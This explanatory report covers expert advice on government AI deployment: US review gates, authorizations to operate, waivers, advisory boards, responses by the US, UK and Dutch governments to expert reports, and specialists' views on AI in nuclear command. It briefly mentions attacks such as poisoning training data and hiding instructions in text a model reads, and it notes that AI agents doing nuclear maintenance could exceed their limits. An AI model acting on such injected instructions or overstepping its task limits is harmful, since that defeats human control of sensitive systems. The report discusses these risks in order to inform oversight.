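# Expert advice in government decisions to deploy AI, from civilian agencies to nuclear command

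## Who advises governments on deploying AI, and what force does the advice have?

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks ranging from answering citizens' questions to sorting satellite images for the armed forces. Before an agency deploys such a system, it normally hears from scientists, test engineers, lawyers, security assessors and, where the system touches nuclear forces, specialists in deterrence. Each understands some part of the matter better than the official in charge. Most can only make recommendations, but some conduct reviews that the project has to pass, and a few officials can stop it outright. Statutes, directives and contracts determine who holds which power, and the fullest public record of these documents comes from the United States.

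US policy now favours speed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, directs the Department of Defense (the Department of War, in the Trump administration's usage since 2025), the intelligence agencies and other security agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". The memorandum also requires rigorous testing and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting privacy and civil liberties. It gives officials no rule for deciding what to do when testers ask for more time.

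### One deployment, from proposal to use

In an invented but ordinary case, an analysis branch at a US military command receives several hundred reports a night, and three analysts condense them into a four-page summary for the commander by six in the morning. The branch chief proposes that a large language model, software that generates text from patterns learned from a vast body of writing, should write the first draft. The analysts would correct and sign it.

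She starts with the command's own data scientists, who tell her whether a model can do the task and whether a plain search tool would do it better. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Defense Department body responsible for AI assurance and testing, supports them. She hears from the supplier's engineers at about the same time. They know the model's faults better than anyone in government, but they work for the firm that wants to sell it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that defence contractors will often describe a product in whatever terms win the contract.

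Lawyers read the proposal next. They ask whether the nightly reports contain Americans' personal data, and what the contract lets each side do. The contract terms have become contentious. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Under such a clause, the supplier cannot forbid any use that the law allows. The White House memorandum also prohibits any company from having the means to disable a system that the forces depend on, or to alter it materially without the government's approval. The supplier's engineers can still object to a use, but under these terms their objection is not binding.

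Test and evaluation means measuring whether a system works as required, before and after it goes into service. For the drafting model, testers could feed it six months of old reports, compare its drafts with the summaries analysts wrote at the time, and count the invented facts and missed warnings. They would also have to test the analysts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a policy memo about much graver systems, recommends trials with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An analyst working at five in the morning, for example, may sign a fluent draft with errors they would have caught at noon.

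If the summaries cover foreign nuclear forces, the command might ask a national laboratory for advice. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains the US warhead stockpile and oversees the weapons laboratories, already heads the government's safety testing of leading commercial models for nuclear and radiological risks. Security assessors examine the system's defences and report weaknesses to the official who will decide whether it may run. Auditors usually come much later. An inspector general, or the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, might review the model a year into its use and report whether the command has followed its own rules.

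Appointed boards of outside experts work on general policy and would probably never see this particular model. Their influence can last longer or be weaker than they intended. The Defense Innovation Board proposed AI ethics principles that the Defense Department adopted in 2020, but the department's January 2026 AI strategy does not mention them (Defense One, 2026). That same month, Hegseth ordered the board to merge with the older Defense Science Board. The department scheduled the new board's May 2026 meeting as a closed session, according to its *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting*.

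Scholars and campaigners rarely have access to the system, so they argue about the published policy and hope that Congress, the courts or the press will take up the argument. Four days after the president signed the June memorandum, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington campaign group, wrote that the memorandum paid "lip service" to constitutional rights, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The command does not have to respond to that criticism before switching on the model.

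### Advice, review gate, veto

Advice, in the strict sense, is a view that the deciding official may ignore. US law deliberately limits most outside boards to this role. The United States Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023) chapter records Congress's finding that their function "should be advisory only" and that the responsible official should determine the matter. But when a committee that advises the president makes a public report, the president or a delegate must send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction within a year. The chapter does not cover boards that serve the Central Intelligence Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence can exempt others on grounds of national security.

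A review gate is a check that a project must pass or have formally waived. The clearest American example is in Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on lethal autonomous weapons explains that certain weapons need senior approval twice under the directive. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group that includes lawyers, operational testers and the department's AI office prepares the file, but its technical experts advise the three senior officials who decide at each stage. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the directive's 2023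 revision, told Breaking Defense that the group gathers information while the senior reviewers are "ultimately making the call".

The directive does not apply to the drafting model, which is not a weapon system. But an official can still veto the model's deployment by refusing an authorization to operate, which is a senior official's formal acceptance of the security risk of running a system on government networks. According to NIST (2021), the US standards institute, no federal system may operate without one. The system's owner assembles a package of security and privacy plans, assessment reports and a schedule for fixing known weaknesses. If the system handles personal data, the agency's senior privacy official reviews the package. Then the authorizing official, who cannot be the owner, decides. A deputy may do all the preparatory work but cannot accept the risk. If the authorizing official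 refuses, the system may not start operating, and if it is already running, it must stop all activity.

This veto is strong, but it covers only security, privacy and supply-chain risk. A model that is secure against intruders but occasionally reports troop movements that never happened could well pass. The authorizing official also weighs the needs of the mission, so he or she may approve a system despite the assessors' findings in order to meet a branch chief's deadline.

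A waiver is a recorded decision to let a deployment skip a requirement that would otherwise apply. When the requirement is approval by reviewers, waiving it makes their review advisory. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior weapons review in cases of "urgent military need". The reviewers can still say that the weapon is not ready, and the deputy secretary can consider their reasons, but the weapon goes ahead whatever they conclude.

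A waiver leaves a written record, which advice often does not. The U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees in writing of any waiver under the directive. The effect of the directive's senior review is hard to judge. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review in the directive's first seven years, or those that did had received waivers.

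### Nuclear command, and the line between advising and acting

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, procedures, sensors and links a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit orders. Satellites and radars detect the attack. According to the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, secure conference links then connect the president with senior advisers, including the Secretary of Defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the combatant commanders, and the president considers their recommendations and decides. Other links carry the order to bombers, submarines and land-based missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on NC3 cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, all of which must work during and after an attack.

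AI could enter this machinery in two different roles. Decision support software, such as the invented drafting model, sorts information or drafts assessments and options for a person who then decides. Other systems choose a target and strike it, or carry out some other step, with no further human choice. The usual safeguard against the second role is a human in the loop, which means that a person must act before the system can carry out a given step. With a human "on the loop", the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can halt it.

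These labels describe what a weapon is permitted to do as much as what it can do. According to Just Security, the Altius drone, made by the US firm Anduril, can fly a whole attack mission by itself, but Anduril says an operator must approve each strike, so in practice it runs with a human in the loop. US weapons policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people assume it does. The phrase never appeared in Defense Department policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the policy's 2023 revision. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the US government has said that "appropriate" is a flexible term.

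A system can also move closer to directing action while still being called decision support. If the analysts stop correcting the drafts, the commander is reading the model's assessment under a human signature. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that language models outside NC3 may shape assessments that later feed nuclear planning, sometimes without any note that a model was involved. A summary written for a regional commander could reach nuclear planners this way. Every launch order would still need a human decision, but the person deciding might not know where the account of events came from.

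Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3, but according to the Federation of American Scientists memo, early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI. This apparent disagreement probably comes from different definitions of "AI".

### Why the experts answer different questions

The larger disagreements arise because each profession defines the problem differently. Reliability engineers ask whether the software does what it should. Security specialists ask how an enemy could manipulate it, for instance by planting false examples in its training data or hiding instructions in the text it reads. Nuclear specialists ask about stability between states, meaning whether either side in a crisis would gain, or think it would gain, by striking first.

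The same quality can make a system pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a navy builds software that finds submerged missile submarines. The engineers measure a high detection rate, and the security team finds no way to deceive the software. A nuclear specialist would consider such reliable detection dangerous, because states count on these submarines to survive an attack and retaliate. Shanahan argues that a government that can no longer hide them may lose confidence in its ability to retaliate and feel more pressure to strike early.

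Experts disagree less sharply about the drafting model, but they still assess it in three separate ways. Its error rate may be low and its network well defended, but a rival that learns of it may still wonder how much of its adversary's warning now comes from a machine. Only some institutions make anyone responsible for combining these assessments. The weapons working group includes several professions, but the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the modernization of the US arsenal, has no member who specializes in AI. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes adding two members who do. An official who hears that a system "passed" therefore has to ask which assessment it passed.

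### Who answers for the result

Officials who decide whether to deploy AI are held responsible for delays and failures, but their advisers usually are not. NIST's glossary entry for *authorizing official* describes someone with the authority "to formally assume responsibility" for running a system at an acceptable level of risk. Officials also have reason to avoid delay. When Hegseth merged the two advisory boards, the War Department (2026) announced an end to "indecisive overlapping groups that delay results to the American warfighter".

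If the branch chief gives the testers their two months and her tired analysts miss a warning that the model would have caught, she has to explain why the tool sat unused. If she goes ahead and the model reports a troop movement that never happened, she has to explain that too. The tester who asked for the two months will probably face no questions in either case. Officials know that testers risk little by recommending caution, which gives them a reason to discount warnings, including the good ones. But the warnings may still be right, and the tester's distance from the deadline also makes an honest report possible.

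Suppliers are the main exception, because they can lose business by objecting. The White House memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though an agency head who needs such a company can grant an exception for at most a year. Inside government, a branch chief who waits two months for testing will have little to show for it, because everyone can see the delay but no one can see a failure that the testing prevented.

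## How often do governments adopt the advice they ask for?

In four well-documented cases between 2019 and 2024, American, British and Dutch officials accepted most of expert bodies' advice about military AI. But they usually reworded, narrowed or declined recommendations that would have restricted what the armed forces could build or keep secret, sometimes while announcing that they agreed.

Governments themselves requested only two of the four reports. The Pentagon and the Dutch cabinet each asked their own standing advisers for one. Congress created the national commission on AI that wrote the third. The House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, appointed a group of its own members to write the fourth, so British ministers had to answer a report they had not requested.

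### Two American reports

In 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose ethical principles for the department's use of AI, according to Klare's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (2019). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the board. *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes the members as technology leaders and academics appointed by the department.

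The Defense Innovation Board worked for 15 months. Its summary report, *AI Principles*, describes two public listening sessions, a classified session to look for weaknesses in the draft, and three round tables with AI researchers, retired four-star generals, human rights lawyers and arms control campaigners. In October 2019 the board published five principles. People should exercise appropriate judgment over AI systems and remain responsible for the results. The department should take deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias. Its technical experts should understand the systems and be able to audit them. Each system should have a defined domain of use, and testers should check its safety, security and robustness within that domain throughout its life. Finally, it should be possible to shut down a system that starts behaving in unintended ways.

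The U.S. Army's *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics* reports that the Department of Defense adopted all five principles in 2020 on the Defense Innovation Board's recommendation. A comparison with the board's draft shows that the department also edited them. The board wanted "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of systems that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The department kept the ability to turn systems off but removed the word "escalatory" and the reference to who or what should do it. In the principle on reliability, it replaced "robustness" with "effectiveness". A robust system keeps working in conditions its designers did not plan for, while an effective one may work only in the conditions they planned for. However, the department also changed the board's "should" to "will", which is a firmer promise.

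The board had also made twelve recommendations for putting the principles into practice. The first was to adopt the principles officially, which the department did. Others included setting up a senior steering committee under the deputy secretary, creating benchmarks to compare AI systems with human performance, and sorting every use of AI by its ethical, safety and legal risks. Adopting the five principles did not commit the department to any of these. By January 2026, the department's AI strategy no longer mentioned the principles. The omission does not repeal them, but a programme manager reading the strategy would not learn that they exist.

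The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had fifteen members from government, universities and industry, including executives from Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), a news digest's summary of a Wired article. Schmidt also chaired this commission. Its final report, in March 2021, called for more AI talent and for international cooperation under American leadership. The commission also made proposals on privacy and civil rights, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021). It wanted agencies to assess the risks of their AI systems, audit them, and offer redress to people the systems harmed.

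The NSCAI kept working on its proposals for six months after its final report, whereas most advisory bodies disband once they publish. Its executive director, Yll Bajraktari, said the commissioners would concentrate on getting specific items into the next annual defence act, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. They seem to have done well, as *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* reported that by the time the commission closed that autumn, more than 190 laws passed in 2021 contained its recommendations.

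That number cannot be literally true, because the defence act that President Biden signed on 27 December 2021 was only the 81st law of the Congress that had convened in January. The 190 may be separate provisions within a few large acts, which would still be a lot. But a count of legal text does not show what share of the commission's recommendations Congress took up, and it treats a hiring programme the same as a right to redress.

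### Two European replies

The Lords committee on AI in weapon systems sat for most of 2023 under Lord Lisvane, who later opened the debate on its report, *Proceed with Caution* (House of Lords, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024). Drone Wars, a British campaign group, found the report useful but "hardly radical" in *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), and complained that the committee's members came "entirely from the core of the UK's political and security establishment". In about two dozen of the report's 36 conclusions and recommendations, the committee asked the government to do something.

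In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), UK ministers answered every item the committee raised but refused outright its request for official definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons. The committee described a fully autonomous weapon as one that could identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further action by an operator. The government objected that campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning such weapons. It said a ban might then cover systems that could in principle act alone, even if the armed forces had prevented them from doing so.

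Many of the other answers neither accept nor reject the committee's recommendations. Asked for annual figures on defence spending on AI, the ministry said that AI is hard to separate from the systems that contain it and that the ministry was "exploring medium-term solutions". When the committee called for an independent group to overhaul AI procurement, the ministry promised to examine options, "potentially including an independent body as recommended". The committee also wanted Britain to lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command systems (NC3). The government repeated its existing commitment that humans would keep political control of British nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". This could be mistaken for agreement, but it leaves room for the use of AI in nuclear command that the committee wanted to prohibit.

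The ministry did make concessions on its AI ethics panel, a group of experts from defence, universities, industry and civil society that had met six times since 2021. The committee had said that the government was less transparent than it claimed. The government accepted that it had "more to do" and promised to publish the panel's minutes, membership and terms of reference. It also agreed that operators of autonomous weapons need proper training, but said they need not know as much as a software engineer.

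The UK government ended its reply by saying that the committee's overall message "mirrors the MOD's approach to AI adoption". In the April 2024 debate, the defence minister, the Earl of Minto, told the House of Lords that the government agreed with the advice to proceed with caution. Yet the committee had found that the Ministry of Defence had not lived up to its promise of an "ambitious, safe and responsible" approach, as Computer Weekly reported. The ministry had treated criticism of its performance as support for its policy. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* said that the reply merely confirmed a course the government had already chosen. Peers were divided in the debate, with some asking for much more caution and others for less restraint, which made it easier for ministers to keep their existing policy.

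At the Dutch government's request, two standing bodies reported on autonomous weapons in 2015: the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV), which covers foreign policy and defence, and a committee of international lawyers known by its Dutch initials, CAVV. The government later asked for an update, and AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) made ten recommendations. The two bodies supported investment in partially autonomous weapons under "meaningful human control", which they took to mean that the people using a weapon understand it and its surroundings well enough to make an informed decision. They also called on the government to seek a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which they had not done so emphatically in 2015.

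Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), the Dutch foreign and defence ministers, adopted the recommendation of a ban "in full" in their *Letter of 17 June 2022 to the House of Representatives*, but attached conditions. The ban must not cover the Goalkeeper and Patriot air defence systems, and all states actively developing autonomous weapons should join it. Dutch forces must also remain free to research fully autonomous weapons that an adversary might use, although the councils had wanted to prohibit development as well as use. The ministers also observed that major military powers had little interest in starting a process towards a treaty, and that a treaty without them would probably not work.

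The ministers also accepted meaningful human control as the basis for regulation but declined to endorse a specific definition of it, even though the councils had supplied detailed proposals. Their clearest refusal concerned legal reviews of new weapons. The councils wanted the government to press other states to publish the results, but the ministers said that full disclosure should not be mandatory, citing state security and commercial confidentiality. They also declined to let the Dutch weapons review committee coordinate talks with companies and researchers, because this would distract it from its legal work.

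| Report | Accepted | Reworded or narrowed | Declined | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Innovation Board, 2019 | All five principles | Details of reliability testing and shutdown | No principle | Absent from the January 2026 AI strategy |
| US National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | Many proposals, through legislation | Not clear from the published figure | Not clear from the published figure | Commission closed in 2021 |
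| UK House of Lords committee, 2023 | Operator training; more openness about the ethics panel | Spending figures; procurement body; limits on AI in NC3 | Official definitions of autonomous weapons | Minister repeated in April 2024 that the government agreed with the advice |
| Dutch advisory councils, 2021 | Support for a ban; human control; explainable AI; a future update | Exceptions to the ban; no fixed definition of human control | Mandatory publication of weapon reviews; wider role for the review committee | Diplomacy at the UN and a 2023 summit in The Hague |

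### What a count of adopted items leaves out

The British reply shows how easily a count of adopted advice can mislead. The government flatly disagreed with only two of the 36 items, both about definitions. Counting the other 34 as adopted would give an adoption rate of 94 per cent, but it would mean counting the answer on nuclear command as an adoption.

Two other American bodies have published more careful tallies, but even their adoption rates depend heavily on what counts as adoption. The Future of Defense Task Force's *Future of Defense Taskforce Implementation Report* (2023) found that 14 of the House task force's 55 recommendations had been fully or nearly fully implemented. Another 34 were partly done or under way, and 7 had stalled or faced serious obstacles. The adoption rate is about a quarter if only the first group counts, and almost nine tenths if the second group is included.

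Scores can also go down. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to improve American cyber defence, made 82 recommendations in its original report. FDD's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025), from the Washington think tank that continues the commission's work, rated about 35 per cent as fully implemented, down from 48 per cent a year earlier. A government can stop funding an office or let a programme lapse years after it was recorded as a success. The Pentagon's AI principles would have scored five out of five in 2020, but that score would not have reflected the 2026 strategy.

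A tally also gives every recommendation the same weight. The Dutch ministers accepted the first recommendation, to pay more attention to autonomous weapons, and the tenth, to ask for another update in due course, and together these count for twice as much as the ban.

The most serious problem is that adoption does not show influence. Measuring influence requires knowing what the government would have done without the report. The Lords committee asked ministers to explain how they would put their ethical principles into practice. The government replied that it "entirely agrees" and was about to publish a manual on the subject. When the committee proposed a wider remit for the ethics panel, the government answered that the panel's terms of reference already covered it. Both recommendations could be counted as adopted, though the ministry had done or begun the work anyway.

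Advisers also consider the recipient when deciding what to recommend. The Defense Innovation Board wrote that it did not intend its principles to "restrict the Department's capabilities". If a board leaves out advice the department would refuse, a larger share of its recommendations is likely to be adopted.

Counts of adopted advice occasionally understate advisers' influence. Schmidt said at the 2019 launch that the board had "a little bit of a role in suggesting and promoting" the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, as CSET reported. The center's director at the time, Jack Shanahan, then publicly welcomed the board's principles, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. A tally of the five principles would leave out the board's part in creating the office meant to carry them out. But the advisers who have this kind of influence are already close to the department, and counts still tend to overstate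 influence overall.

### Is it only the cheap advice that succeeds?

These cases support the cynical view that governments adopt advice when it matches their existing plans. The British examples fit this view, as does the Dutch ministers' statement that parts of the recommendation on cooperation with allies were "already part of existing policy". The American board's first principle, on "appropriate levels of judgment", also closely follows the wording of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

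Governments sometimes reject advice that would cost little and take up advice that is expensive. The British government rejected the proposed definition more firmly than anything else in the report, though a definition costs nothing to write. Publishing legal reviews would not have cost the Dutch much either. Congress, however, took up proposals from Bajraktari's commission to train and recruit far more AI specialists, which is expensive. The commission presented its programme as a way to stay ahead of China, and many members of Congress already wanted to spend money on that.

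The ministries protected their freedom to act later. Counting the loss of that freedom as a cost would rescue the theory, but then almost any refusal would confirm it, because some cost can always be found afterwards. A fairer test is to ask, before reading the ministry's reply, whether a recommendation would stop it from doing something it does now or wants to be able to do. By that test, we would expect the British definitions and the Dutch disclosure rule to be rejected, as they were, and the American principles to be adopted.

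The Dutch ban is the hardest case for this theory, because ministers accepted it even though it would rule out a whole class of weapons. Their conditions removed most of the immediate constraint, since existing air defences and research could continue and nothing would happen until other states agreed. Still, the Netherlands had "for a long time" been among the countries unwilling to embrace a ban, Hoekstra and Ollongren wrote, and it supported one after the councils' report. The government then worked for a ban through the UN talks on autonomous weapons and by organising an international summit on military AI, according to its answers to the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house.

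The councils probably deserve some, but not all, of the credit for this. Salima Belhaj, a member of parliament, had already put forward her own proposal on autonomous weapons, and the government had answered it in July 2021, five months before the councils reported. Ministers would have been under some pressure to act even without the councils' report.

The four reports suggest that advice can change a government's stated aims sooner than it changes what its forces are allowed to do. But four reports are too few to establish a general rule, and all of them concern military AI, where governments guard their freedom of action more closely than they might in a benefits office.

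### Who advises Washington now

The American bodies in these cases no longer exist in the same form. In April 2025 the Pentagon dismissed the members of most of its advisory boards, including the Defense Innovation Board. In January 2026 a merger replaced that board with the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, whose members the defence secretary appoints. Federal law lets the public attend an advisory committee's meetings and read its papers unless an exemption applies. The new board's May 2026 meeting was closed, so outsiders could not follow its discussion as they had followed the old board's work on AI principles in 2019.

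Congress has ordered the Pentagon to form an AI steering committee. The old board had recommended one six years earlier, though the two proposals differ in detail. The committee has a broad remit but no dedicated staff or budget, and LawAI, a legal research institute, doubts it will achieve much unless its leaders put real effort into it. The committee must meet at least once every three months and report to congressional committees by 31 January 2027, by which time it may have met only three or four times.

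NSPM-11, the June 2026 White House memorandum on AI in national security, orders the creation of an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a new channel for "non-governmental AI talent" to support federal work "as needed". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* calls the members "top non-governmental experts". The director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring, must organise the reserve with the Secretary of Homeland Security. But the memorandum required them only to "initiate efforts" to establish it within 120 days, by 3 October 2026, so a planning meeting might have been enough to meet the deadline.

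The memorandum names no members and does not specify whether they would advise on policy or only help agencies with technical work. It contains no rule about conflicts of interest, which matters because many of the best-qualified people work for AI suppliers. It also does not require anyone to publish what the experts say. The law on advisory committees covers groups, so it will not apply if agencies consult the experts one at a time. The 2021 commission had proposed a comparable civilian reserve of technologists. Officials may have taken the idea from that proposal, but the memorandum does not mention the commission, and they could easily have thought of it independently.

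On 4 October 2026, the day after that deadline, President Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists four members: Clayton, who leads it; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who as head of the personnel office is also responsible for the expert reserve. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) describes Clayton and Ferguson as joint heads. The group reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

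All four are federal officials, and Trump assigned them to coordinate the government's work on AI. He said the task force would also consult people outside the government: consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. He did not list scientists or test engineers, though the companies could send some of theirs.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-October the task force had begun work with a 120-day deadline and had told AI laboratories to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The 120 days end in February 2027. The law on advisory committees exempts groups made up entirely of federal employees, so it will not require the task force to open its meetings or publish the advice it receives as long as the membership stays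 as announced.

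## What do nuclear experts recommend about AI in nuclear command?

The House of Lords committee wanted to prohibit AI in nuclear command systems (NC3). American specialists who have written on the subject since 2025 mostly recommend less than a ban. They want people to keep making the launch decision, but they disagree about how much AI should shape the information and options that lead up to it.

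A complete ban in the United States would mean removing software already in service. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 officials, academics and policy specialists. They understood that early warning and signals processing already use what they called "classic" AI, which follows rules that programmers wrote. They knew of no US guidance for judging proposals to add more AI, and no agreed way to compare it with other changes that might achieve the same result.

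The workshop rated the uses of AI by function, and two later assessments did much the same. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who formerly worked on strategic stability for the Joint Staff, wrote one of them for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the record of a larger meeting. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, sorted examples into high, medium and low risk. All these ratings are based on the judgement of experienced people rather than tests of a system. The ratings agree about maintenance and launch authority, and differ most over planning.

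| Function | Long, 2026 | Federation of American Scientists workshop, 2025 | Hays, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Useful; modest risk of false alarms | Low stakes for rule-based software, riskier for generative AI | Low for monitoring sensors; high if an opaque model drives a launch on warning |
| Intelligence | No risky results so far from machine-read imagery | Useful for combining sources, riskier for generative AI | Medium where software chooses what leaders see |
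| Communications | Lower risk | Useful for verifying signals, riskier for generative AI | Medium where rerouting could cut out a decision-maker |
| Planning and targeting | Less risky | Higher risk | Medium |
| Presidential decision | Riskier with each step from reference book to adviser | Higher risk | High where leaders treat advice as authoritative under time pressure |
| Force direction | Risky if AI redesigns an attack as it happens | Launch authority off limits | High without human authorization |
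| Maintenance and logistics | Modest or negligible risk | Little risk | Low |

### Warning and intelligence

Early warning has used automation since the 1950s. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain that rule-based software identifies a missile launch and its trajectory from satellite and radar data, and human operators then check the result. At NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, the Pathfinder system combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that was previously kept in separate systems. According to Hays, the US Missile Defense Agency has also experimented with AI that picks out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings.

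Long suggests going further by adding intelligence about an adversary's nuclear readiness and patrol patterns. He thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is modest compared with the risk in the present semi-automated system. The statistical case is sound, because a strange signal in a quiet week is more likely to be a fault than the same signal during a war. But in a crisis, such as when the adversary's submarines have just left port, the same reasoning makes a faulty sensor reading look more like an attack, at the moment when a false alarm could do the most harm. Officers already adjust for context in their heads, but a commander can ask them what they assumed.

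The type of software also matters. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) distinguishes rule-based systems, which apply the same rules each time and so give reproducible results, from neural networks, which find patterns in data in ways that people struggle to follow. This difference probably explains why the 2025 workshop called early warning a low-stakes use, while the Federation of American Scientists memo on risk assessment lists it among much higher-stakes uses. The workshop was describing the rule-based software now in service, and the memo mainly covers generative models.

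AI is already used in intelligence work close to nuclear planning. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses machine learning to initially process satellite images because there are too many for people to examine. Long points out that these images are the basis for much US targeting, both nuclear and conventional. He thinks the software may prevent mistakes like the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

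Shanahan worries more about language models, which he considers too brittle and opaque today for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. He wants leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever an assessment supporting nuclear options has used one. That rule would be easy to adopt, but it would catch only the uses that the analyst knows about. An analyst who quotes another agency's summary may not know how that agency wrote it.

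### Communications, planning and the decision itself

US nuclear forces receive their orders as Emergency Action Messages, by landline or radio. An attack could destroy many of those links, and AI might find the surviving routes faster than people could. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has been developing software agents to defend networks under attack, according to Hays. He also warns that rerouting software might bypass someone who should take part in the decision, and that authority would then pass in practice to whoever was still connected, without anyone having chosen to transfer it.

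Planners already use modelling tools, for instance to plot bomber routes. AI could help them draft new strike options during a crisis, when none of the prepared plans fits. Long puts planning towards the safer end, but participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop put it among the riskier uses, because plans require large amounts of data about the adversary that come from observation rather than theory. They also said they worried less about output that people can check without time pressure. By that standard both ratings can be right, because staff can spend months checking a peacetime plan but may have less than an hour to check an option drafted in the middle of a war.

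For the decision itself, the president has a binder of reference material known as the Black Book. Long imagines replacing it in stages. A tablet could show the same pages, then add three-dimensional displays and links to databases. Later it could guess what the president wants to know, and finally it could recommend courses of action with arguments for and against. He thinks each step could be reasonable but is probably riskier than the one before. Because no single step turns the reference book into an adviser, it is hard to say where to stop.

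Strategic Command, which directs US nuclear forces, told Congress in 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Mishra and Reiner contrast this with the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy, which did not mention AI. Yet according to Hays, the United States has not explicitly decided to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command, control and communications.

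Many specialists are wary of using AI to "accelerate" nuclear decision-making. At the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 meeting, one panellist argued that slowness can calm a crisis because it gives diplomats time to talk. Participants in the 2025 workshop feared that quicker analysis would push leaders to decide sooner, leaving them less time even though the software was meant to give them more.

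Force direction means carrying out the president's orders. In Long's example, a missile fails at launch, and AI could immediately work out whether another missile could cover the same target and which target that would leave uncovered. A state that could do this might need fewer weapons. Long still considers this one of the riskier uses of AI, even if the AI needed the same presidential authorization as a human operator.

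Experts most widely support using AI for maintenance. Software can predict when a part will fail, and Long thinks AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, could be especially useful for routine work such as updating cryptographic keys. But Shanahan sees "enormous risks to nuclear operations" in such agents, because giving them a task is much easier than enforcing limits on what they do. An agent that updates keys would need access to some of the most sensitive equipment in the system, so even routine maintenance could be risky.

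Cyber defence raises the same difficulty. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) cites NC3 cybersecurity as its example of continuing progress, and the 2026 meeting's report lists finding software vulnerabilities among the uses to try first. A tool that only looks for vulnerabilities is fairly easy to contain, but if it also repairs them, it can break something.

### How much AI to admit

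The most restrictive specialists would keep AI well away from the launch decision and demand strong reasons for using it near warning systems. Shanahan invokes the precautionary principle. He expects the dangers of faster decisions and less human involvement to outweigh the benefits, and thinks further study may justify outright bans in some areas. The 2025 workshop's report recommends keeping AI out of the most sensitive components, such as launch authority, and first asking whether a change of doctrine or a simpler upgrade would achieve the same goal. For example, a government that gave up launching on warning would gain more time than any software could provide, though it would then have to rely on the forces that survived an attack.

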